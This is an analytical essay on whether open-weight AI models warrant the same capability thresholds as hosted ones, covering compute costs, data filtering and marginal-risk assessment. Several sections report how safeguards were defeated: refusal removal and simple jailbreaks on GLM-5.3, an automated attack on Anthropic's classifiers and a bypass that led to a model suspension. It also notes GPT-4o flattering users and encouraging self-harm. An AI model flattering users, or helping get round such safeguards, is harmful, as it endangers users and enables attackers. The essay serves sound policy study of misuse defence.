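UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, stresses that most of these losses are permanent. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, a hosted model that OpenAI updated in April 2025. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

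Users who aren't trying to misuse an open model lose less protection. A business that downloads the model and doesn't modify it keeps the refusals, and it can run its own filters. Z.ai's protections for GLM-5.3 included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen. An honest operator may welcome all of these, but an attacker will run the model without the screening and monitoring, leaving only the refusals to overcome.

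People who host an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards "regardless of their robustness," according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency. This applies even to GLM-5.2, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found was potentially harder to talk out of its refusals than other Chinese open-weight models.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

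The most detailed recent comparison is *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September. It reports tests of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 against Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability and given it only to vetted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

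ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into complete working attacks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That gap is small enough to be chance. In Anthropic's benchmark, which asks a model to take full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Four other models, including GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored zero.

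The researchers also worked alongside the models. One researcher spent less than an hour over the course of a day directing GLM-5.3, which found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two publicly known flaws. That attack took 20 minutes of a person's time, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40 in fees.

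GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request. Fasano and colleagues then tried three simple ways around its safeguards, and it complied with 64%, 92% and 100% of the harmful requests. None of the attacks worked on the safeguarded Claude models. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* warns that the three rates come from different test conditions, so 100% doesn't mean every attack on GLM-5.3 succeeds.

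Only the 100% result required changing the weights. The other two results reflect how well Z.ai trained the model to refuse, and Z.ai might have done better. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude therefore reflects both whether the weights are public and how much effort each company put into safeguards. Testing one model with and without its hosted safeguards would separate these two factors.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400, according to ITmedia. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,200. Either sum is small for a criminal group. The original model refused over 90% of requests on standard sets of harmful questions. The altered version refused about 3% on one set, 2% on another and 12% on a third. It did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and scored only a few percent lower on some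 of the cyber tests.

Most attackers wouldn't even have to pay $1,200, because several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Once one person removes an open model's refusals and publishes the result, everyone else can use it. Someone who gets past a hosted model's safeguards can also share the method, but the provider may then find out and block it.

### Outside checks on Anthropic's results

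The sceptical Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells closed models in competition with Z.ai. The article also says it is unsurprising that the refusals can be removed.

Other testers confirm much of what Anthropic reports about GLM-5.3. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, before Anthropic's study, that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. It estimated that the model was about four months behind the US frontier, counting US models that only vetted users can reach. Barry estimates a longer gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Both estimates are consistent with GLM-5.3 nearly matching Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests, since Mythos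 Preview was already months old by then.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has seen from an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, somewhat different assessment.

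Like Z.ai, DeepSeek has released a model with weak refusals. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. Attackers with little skill got past its built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including biological weapons and terrorism.

These results support Anthropic's account of the open model. Its claim that the attacks failed against Claude warrants more caution, because the company was testing its own product.

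### Expert testers still get past hosted safeguards

UK AISI says it has found ways past the safeguards of every model it has tested. An automated attack from the institute defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters built to block dangerous requests. Anthropic found that simple attacks failed against these filters, but a determined expert could probably still get through.

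This is the best evidence for the parity argument. But the institute also reports that some safeguards now take more time, effort and expertise to break. A safeguard that an expert team eventually breaks may still stop nearly everyone else.

Hosted safeguards can greatly reduce the number of attackers who get help even if they often fail against experts. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of 100 would-be attackers are novices and 10 are experts, and that the safeguards stop 99% of the novices but only half of the experts. The hosted model would then help about six people, one novice and five experts, while an open-weight model without safeguards would help all 100.

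The model may also help the 89 additional novices whom the safeguards stop more than it helps experts, who could do much of the work without it. But if the model mainly helps experts work faster, as it might in hacking, hosted safeguards protect less than the number of people stopped suggests, because they let through half of the attackers who can use the model best.

The example also assumes that novices can't use an expert's method. If an expert publishes a bypass that works on any request, the hosted model may briefly offer no more protection than an open one. The difference in protection then depends on how quickly the developer fixes the bypass. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating the severity of bypasses. It has also set up a programme for security researchers to report suspected bypasses of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but bypasses that attackers keep secret are harder to find.

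Hosted protection is therefore hard to express as a single number. The break-even condition from the previous section depends on the share of real attackers that safeguards stop, but testers measure how often a particular attack works. Anthropic's result of zero and the British institute's consistent success could both be accurate for the same safeguards.

### The June 2026 suspension

Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 went offline in June 2026 because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. The US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5, which led Anthropic to suspend the model worldwide, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. SecureWorld's *Alert* says that Anthropic complied within hours and that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, blamed the company for declining to fix the bypass on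 the government's terms.

About two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, such as cyber defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure. Fable 5, which anyone could sign up for, stayed offline longer.

Supporters of equal thresholds can point out that the safeguards on one of the most closely guarded hosted models had apparently failed. But because the model was hosted, the government could respond within hours and later restore access for defenders before the general public. The two sides never agreed on how serious the bypass was, so the case is better evidence that recall works than that this recall was necessary.

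The suspension also hurt defenders, who lost Mythos 5 for two weeks along with everyone else, and it showed foreign businesses that a decision in Washington could take away a tool they relied on. Recalling a hosted model also protects less when people can turn to a capable open one. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, during the suspension, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

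MacCarthy thinks governments could do something similar to a dangerous open model by banning it. Most people download weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon and Google, all of which are subject to US law. He thinks a ban would push the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary users. He may be right about most users, but anyone planning an attack could keep a copy made before the ban.

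### Safeguards built into the weights

An open model could be safer if some protection remained after someone downloaded and tampered with it. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. If the model had never learned the relevant virology, removing its refusals would have helped him little.

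Filtering training data aims to remove dangerous material before training begins, leaving no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. In one, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

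The results of filtering vary. One study found that a version of filtering applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and works poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Larger models may need more thorough filtering, because they can learn from fewer examples or piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless text. A developer may not find out that its filter failed until the end of an expensive training run.

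Two other approaches apply to a model that has already learned something dangerous. Unlearning is meant to erase the knowledge, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make it hard to restore. Transformer reports criticism that such methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against attackers, though Özcan and her co-authors think it is far too early to dismiss them.

Modular training would keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model. The developer could leave that part in a hosted version for vetted users and delete it before publishing the weights. This avoids training two models, but it works only if the knowledge stays in that part, and an attacker could still try to teach the published version what was deleted.

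Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can at best make this too burdensome. A useful test would therefore report how much money, data and expertise it takes to restore the dangerous ability, and compare that with the few thousand dollars it took to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. Restoring the ability has to be hard even for the best-equipped person who might try, because that person can then publish the result. Filtering the training data also can't stop someone from giving the model the removed papers to read.

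Even perfect filtering doesn't support using the same capability threshold for open-weight and hosted models. A filtered model is less capable in the dangerous field, so it may fall below a threshold that the full model exceeds. A company could then publish the filtered weights and offer the full model only as a hosted service. People who want more open models would benefit, but the company would still be treating equally dangerous models differently.

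Filtering training data would help more in biology than in hacking. A general-purpose assistant would still be useful to nearly everyone without most knowledge of virology. But programming is one of the main things people want from these models, and much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the unsolved problems of filtering.

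## Do compute and skill keep attackers from running open weights?

Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but few people own a computer that can run it. Someone who uses Claude or ChatGPT needs only a browser. Defenders of equal thresholds say this difference makes up for much of the protection lost when a developer publishes weights, because most would-be attackers lack the money and skill to run a model near the frontier. They can add that the most dangerous models tend to be the largest, and so the hardest to run.

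### What running a large model takes

To produce answers at a useful speed, a computer has to keep a model's parameters in fast memory attached to accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, saves memory but makes the parameters less precise.

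*Local Models in Mid-2026* (2026), a personal blog post, lists Z.ai's GLM-5 at 744 billion parameters. The figures below assume that GLM-5.2 is the same size. Kimi K3, the largest open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's model page, *Kimi K3*. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, according to Narahari (2026).

| Bits per parameter | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
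|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB (11 H200s) | 5,600 GB (40 H200s) |
| 8 | 744 GB (6 H200s) | 2,800 GB (20 H200s) |
| 4 | 372 GB (3 H200s) | 1,400 GB (10 H200s) |

These counts cover only the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and an agent reading through a company's files can need a lot. Data centres usually put H200s in servers of eight, which hold 1,128 GB in total. GLM-5.2 fits on one such server at 8 bits, with 384 GB to spare, but not at 16 bits. Kimi K3 needs two servers even at 4 bits, the format in which Moonshot released it.

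Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), which cuts the arithmetic by about 96%. According to Intelligibberish (2026), a website that ranks open models, this design "saves compute but not memory." All the parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

The operator also needs serving software to split the model across the chips and handle requests. To run the model as an agent, the operator needs a harness, or agent framework, such as OpenClaw.

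### Two estimates of the cost

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026) that "far fewer actors" would have the resources to run an open Mythos than to download it. He guessed that Mythos might have about 8 trillion parameters. Running a model that size would take roughly 100 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at about $10,000 a day. He concluded that an open Mythos would give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet."

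Lambert warned readers not to treat his numbers as ground truth, but the hardware estimate is reasonable if the guess about the model's size is right. At 8 bits per parameter, 8 trillion parameters take up 8,000 GB. That is exactly the combined memory of 100 H100s with 80 GB each, which leaves no room for the other data needed to run the model.

Two months later, Saxe wrote that eight H200s in a warehouse would be enough to run GLM-5.2 privately. That also fits the arithmetic if the operator uses the 8-bit version.

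From 1 October 2026, the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $5.40 for an H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those prices, renting Lambert's 100 H100s for 30 days would cost $324,000, and renting Saxe's eight H200s for the same period would cost about $31,100.

Rental prices vary a lot between providers. At the mid-October rate for completed rentals in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), Lambert's cluster would cost about $197,000 a month. For Saxe's server, the July price list in Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) implies a range from $20,100 a month at Hyperbolic to about $39,600 for the most expensive option at AWS. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a buyer in southern China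 wanted H200 servers for under 134,000 yuan a month each (about $19,000 at seven yuan to the dollar), and that one provider called that workable.

Lambert's estimate is about ten times Saxe's, mostly because it is for a model with 8 trillion parameters, nearly 11 times the 744 billion in Saxe's. The two writers mainly disagree about how large a model an attacker needs, not about hardware.

In July, GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute for Mythos. CAISI found that it earned 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, which awards points for each step towards full control of a program, while Mythos Preview earned 57.2%. But by September, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests. If GLM-5.3 runs on about the same hardware as GLM-5.2, then within five months of Lambert's article an attacker could get much the same hacking ability for about a tenth of the price he gave. Lambert had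 partly allowed for this. He was optimistic that open models could stay close to the frontier in coding, which companies can improve with public data, and he didn't know how much of Mythos's hacking ability came from coding skill alone.

His point about the harness has also held up less well. He expected Mythos to depend on its own complex tools, which would not come with the weights. That may be true of Mythos, but Kimi K3 does about equally well with different harnesses. On a software test called DeepSWE, it scored 67.5% with the harness Moonshot built for it and 67.3% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source one. On one of Moonshot's own tests, it did slightly better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with Moonshot's harness. An attacker can therefore use a publicly available harness, at least for work that resembles programming.

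Kimi K3 may support Lambert less than its recommended hardware suggests. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving it, according to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips. Using 64 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would cost about $500,000 a month at the late-November price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That recommendation is for companies with many customers. A single attacker could fit the weights on two servers with eight H200s each for about $62,200 a month, although the model might run slowly. Thunder Compute says that even compressed versions reach a practical speed only on chips of the B200 and B300 generation.

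### Renting the hardware

An attacker doesn't have to buy these chips or rent them for a whole month. At Nebius's price, an eight-H200 server costs $43.20 an hour. He can try the model for an afternoon, delete everything, and come back when he needs it again. He might also use a stolen cloud account, just as suspected members of ShinyHunters used a stolen key to Claude.

H200 rents rose 160% between January and September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so Saxe's server would have cost about $12,000 a month at the start of the year. Chips were also hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. The shortage is a bigger problem for a company that wants thousands of chips for a year than for a criminal who wants eight for a weekend, though the criminal may have to ask several providers.

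Renting compute does leave records of the customer, the payment and when the machines were running, even if the provider never sees what the customer typed. Governments can therefore act through the provider after a developer has published the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

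Existing limits on chip rental are meant to restrict Chinese firms' access, not to stop small attackers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to firms outside China. It also reports that Moonshot discussed renting 8,000 or more chips in Europe. A rule that catches a customer of that size could easily miss one who rents a thousandth as much. To stop small attackers, providers would have to check the identity of everyone who rents even a single server, which would also burden the small companies and researchers whom open weights are supposed to help.

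### Letting someone else run the model

An attacker can avoid the hardware problem by paying a company that already runs the model. One server can handle many users at once, so they can share its cost. If 100 customers split the $31,100 a month for GLM-5.2, each pays $311. The attacker also needs no skill in running models, because using the service is much like using ChatGPT.

Some hosts promise to keep no record of what customers send. *How far behind are open models?* explains that people who test AI models choose such hosts so that their private test questions don't leak. An attacker would also value that promise.

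The host doesn't always need to remove the model's refusals either. The original GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it without an openly malicious purpose, though it refused most requests that stated one. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models that CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. An attacker whose request is refused can turn to a service that sells an altered model, such as Abliteration.ai.

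Hosts have some drawbacks for criminals. A commenter on Saxe's article suggested that attackers had been slow to adopt DeepSeek's V4 models because large models are hard to set up and third-party hosts may be monitoring their users. This is only one person's guess, but it fits the behavior of attackers in earlier sections who tried to avoid logging. Attackers who use a criminal host also have to trust other criminals with their plans.

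Governments can pressure lawful hosts. The Trump administration has reportedly considered an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Such an order would make access less convenient but leave existing copies in circulation, as would the ban that MacCarthy proposes for dangerous open models.

Third-party hosting is the most serious problem for the argument from compute. Even if few people can run a large model, for most kinds of misuse an attacker needs only one of them to run it for him.

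### Compressed versions

Quantisation can shrink a model a good deal without making it much worse. CAISI ran the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai seems to offer its customers, and got about the same results as Z.ai on two tests of science and mathematics. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits, so the smallest official version of Kimi K3 is also the best.

GLM-5.2 compressed to 4 bits would fit on four H200s, with enough memory left to run it, and would cost about $15,600 a month. It may lose more quality than Kimi K3 does, because compressing a model after training degrades it more than training it for the smaller format.

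Small losses from compression matter more in long tasks than in single questions, where a user might never notice them. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right in a row. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of its attempts. If compression lowers the success rate per step to 98%, it finishes only 13%. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the drop would usually be smaller.

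Even when compressed, the largest models are too large to run well on a home computer. A high-end gaming card has 24 to 32 GB of memory, and GLM-5.2 needs more than ten times as much even at 4 bits per weight. People can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory or on its drive, but then the model runs very slowly.

### Smaller models catch up

An attacker who can't afford a large model can also wait for a small one that is just as good. Epoch AI last estimated this wait for consumer hardware in August 2025, when it found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists the group's work on the subject, has newer estimates for open models of any size but none for consumer hardware.

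Two models in the August 2025 data illustrate the lag. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in December 2024. Seven months later, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74%. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 16 GB of memory.

Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. A comparison of scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs, supports this warning. Intelligibberish lists a score of 77.2% for Qwen 3.6 27B, which runs on one gaming card, while CAISI measured 75.3% on the same test for GLM-5.2, a model with 27 times as many parameters. CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other testers', but the small model is still unlikely to be as good at programming.

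Public tests can also understate how far GLM-5.2 is behind the frontier. It scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified against 89.6% for Mythos Preview, but on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between languages, it scored 41.7% against 80.1%. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that also holds for small models, those that run on home hardware are one to two years behind the frontier, rather than the headline estimate of six to twelve months. The barrier would then last longer, but still not very long.

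The price of hosted models has also fallen. According to Epoch AI, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If the cost of running a private model fell at the same rate, a capability that costs $31,100 a month today would cost about $3,100 in two years. Hosted prices are an imperfect guide to what an attacker would pay for his own server, and this also limits the UK AI Security Institute's price comparison, which uses advertised hosted prices. But even if chip rents rise, the cost per task can keep falling as long as newer models need fewer chips.

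Someone who wants to publish a large model can still argue that if a small model matches it next year, the extra risk comes mostly from whoever publishes the small one. GLM-5.2, for example, will always have 744 billion parameters. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because large open models make it easier to build good small ones. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained on answers from its large model R1. This version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47% for the earlier Qwen model of the same size. With open weights, anyone can generate such answers in any quantity, and no provider can ban them for it.

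### Does the model supply the missing skill?

Running a model and carrying out an attack take different skills, and only the skill of running a model is needed for open weights but not for hosted models. A novice who doesn't know how to break into a network or handle a virus is equally limited with an open model and a hosted one of the same capability. His lack of skill makes both models less dangerous, so it isn't a reason to give them the same threshold.

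Running a large model well takes some care. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and repeated some of Z.ai's tests to check its setup. Even professional hosts sometimes make setup mistakes, and *How far behind are open models?* notes that bugs can make a model slightly worse without anyone noticing at first. A novice could easily make such mistakes and blame the model for the poor results.

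But this is ordinary technical work that many companies do. A hosted chatbot will help with it, because a request for help setting up a server looks innocent. The attacker also doesn't have to remove the model's refusals himself, since other people publish versions without them. I expect the skill barrier to delay a determined novice by days or weeks rather than stop him.

It is harder to say whether a model supplies the skill for the attack itself, which depends on how much of the task the model can do alone. Saxe expects criminals to manage teams of agents that break into a network and spread through it with little human involvement. The evidence so far mostly measures how much time people save. Anthropic's researchers spent little time on the $20.40 exploit they built with GLM-5.3-Flash, but they knew what to ask for and could tell whether the exploit worked. A better test would give the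 same model to novices and experts and compare how far each group gets. The closest test in biology is a laboratory trial with novices, which used models from mid-2025.

### Which attackers the barrier stops

The cost depends heavily on how long the attacker needs the model. The table gives the cost of renting a private copy by the hour at Nebius's October prices.

| | GLM-5.2 on 8 H200s | Kimi K3 on 16 H200s | Lambert's guess at Mythos on 100 H100s |
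|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours | $130 | $260 | $1,350 |
| Four days | $4,100 | $8,300 | $43,200 |
| 30 days | $31,100 | $62,200 | $324,000 |

Someone can load a model and ask it some difficult questions in three hours, but the attack on Taiwan's government lasted four days.

A lone novice can afford three hours of compute but probably not a month. For a long campaign, he would have to use a third-party host or a smaller model. The operator in Taiwan whom Acronis investigated used a smaller model, which made his attacks less effective but didn't stop them.

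An extortion group can treat $31,100 a month as a business expense and earn some of it back by selling access to others. Many more groups would be unable to afford Lambert's $324,000. If a dangerous ability exists only in a model of that size, the hardware barrier is a real reason to expect fewer attackers, at least until a smaller model has the same ability.

States can afford the hardware to run open-weight models. According to Tom's Hardware, a rack of B300s sells for about $600,000 internationally, and one reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Even the higher price is small for a national intelligence agency. States also gain less from any one release than other attackers do, because many already have skilled hackers and some already have capable models.

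The barrier therefore mostly stops the attackers who would have done the least damage. Those who remain tend to have more money and skill than average, so a barrier that halved the number of attackers would reduce the expected harm by less than half. The earlier invented example assumed that one in ten would-be attackers could run the open model. That share may be too high for a private copy of a model as large as Lambert's Mythos, but it is probably far too low for GLM-5.2 on someone else's server.

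Compute requirements give the least protection when an attacker needs a few good answers and can do the rest of the work without the model. Someone with a biology project might get stuck 20 times in a year. Renting a private copy of GLM-5.2 for three hours each time would cost about $2,600 for all 20 sessions, and a third-party host would probably charge much less.

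## If comparable weights are already public, does another release add risk?

An attacker who can run a large open model gains little from a new one if he can already download something just as good. Under the marginal-risk argument, a developer is therefore responsible only for the risk that its release adds. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so withholding an equally capable set deprives users of a useful model and barely hinders attackers.

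The industry has largely accepted that a model's risk should be judged against what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum says safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than being about as effective as existing tools.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for measuring marginal risk. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method has six steps, which they applied to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. These were their answers in February 2024:

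1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Lone hackers, small groups or states could use models to find flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to guard against all of them. They also had good tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, search their own software for flaws, and pay outsiders who report them.
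4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way. When they showed the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open model, both found the flaw. A hosted provider can watch for such requests, but it may struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer checking his own work.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can add language models to their own fuzzers, and they have better access to the systems they protect.
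6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that stronger models won't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" used a six-step method to assess marginal risk, and concluded that it was low for automated vulnerability detection. The same steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find. The method therefore doesn't automatically favour release.

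Some of the answers on vulnerability detection are now out of date. Acronis investigated an operator in Taiwan who used altered open models to help break into real organisations, which is close to the evidence that was missing at step four. The assumption that defenders have better access is also weaker now that anyone can download GLM-5.3, which nearly matches a model that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

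### What the evidence lacked

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The study of targeted phishing emails, for example, included little about how well existing email filters work. The study of cyberattacks didn't compare open models with closed ones or with information already on the internet.

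Kapoor and colleagues noted that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but that the internet could too. Two studies from early 2024 had found that language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack. Kapoor and colleagues found that the six incomplete studies, on their own, hadn't demonstrated an increased risk. This doesn't show that the risk was low, because an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

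Since then, testers have compared many open models with closed ones, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. These comparisons measure what a model can do, which covers only part of step four. They provide little evidence of how well existing defences would hold up. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, although the report they cite for this dates from January 2025.

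It is also hard to know what is already public. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has the infrastructure to evaluate the thousands of open models. Testing what each could do after tampering takes a lot of computing power, and new models keep arriving. Even Hugging Face struggles to identify and remove models that break its content rules. A developer who says a release adds nothing new is comparing it with the few models that someone has tested.

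### How OpenAI used the argument for gpt-oss

OpenAI relied partly on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond existing technology, when it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do little once the weights are out. This could also be a reason to give more weight to total risk, since a model that nobody can withdraw will still be available if the danger turns out to be greater than expected.

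The researchers tested a version of the larger gpt-oss model that they had made as dangerous as they could. They compared it with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with Perplexity's Deep Research, apparently a version of R1 that can browse the web. Their closed baseline was OpenAI's o3, and for biology they used a version that doesn't refuse requests. They also had scores from human experts on some tests.

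OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had placed o3 below that level but was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted product, as High.

The biology results for the worst-case gpt-oss were as follows.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
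| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit (average) | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

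The cybersecurity tests compared gpt-oss only with o3, and gpt-oss scored lower on every one. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably be detected doing so on a live system.

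Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was publicly available but didn't significantly advance the frontier. They say the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

One limitation of the study strengthens this conclusion. The researchers didn't adapt the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. Other limitations are less reassuring. Some scores were uncertain by several percentage points, and most of the tests used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. The study also compared only test scores, but a model that is easier to run or adapt can increase risk without scoring higher. Finally, OpenAI was judging its own model, and its tests mostly put gpt-oss below o3, while outside tests by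 SecureBio put the two about level.

### Compared with what?

The result of a marginal-risk assessment depends on the baseline. The version of o3 that never refused was meant to represent the most an attacker could get out of the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. That is a sensible upper limit, but the public had no access to that version, so a slightly weaker open model could still be the best tool available to most attackers.

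Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an attacker's chance of completing a harmful project is 2% without AI, 4% with the best existing open model, 6% with a new open model, and 8% with the best hosted model if its safeguards fail. Suppose also that the safeguards fail for 5% of attackers. Before the new release, that 5% have an 8% chance and the rest have a 4% chance, for an average of 4.2%. After the release, the rest have a 6% chance, and the average rises to 6.1%.

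| Baseline | Chance before release | Added by release |
|---|---|---|
| Tools without AI | 2% | 4 points |
| Best existing open model | 4% | 2 points |
| Best hosted model, with no safeguards | 8% | Nothing |
| What attackers can actually use | 4.2% | 1.9 points |

The release adds nearly two points, even though it looks harmless when compared with the unrestricted hosted model. A closed model with working safeguards is a poor substitute for open weights for attackers, so its existence doesn't justify publishing them. If the safeguards failed for half of attackers, the release would add only one point, so the parity argument about weak safeguards matters here too.

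*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Some may compare a model with the technology of 2023 and others with the most dangerous model already available, so two companies can both report a small marginal risk and mean different things.

The argument is strongest when an equally capable open model is already public. Neither a new open release nor a new hosted model, even one with poor safeguards, then adds much risk. This supports equal capability thresholds up to the level of the best public weights, mainly because neither threshold would prevent much misuse there. It gives no reason for equal thresholds above that level, where developers must decide whether to release a more dangerous model than any already available.

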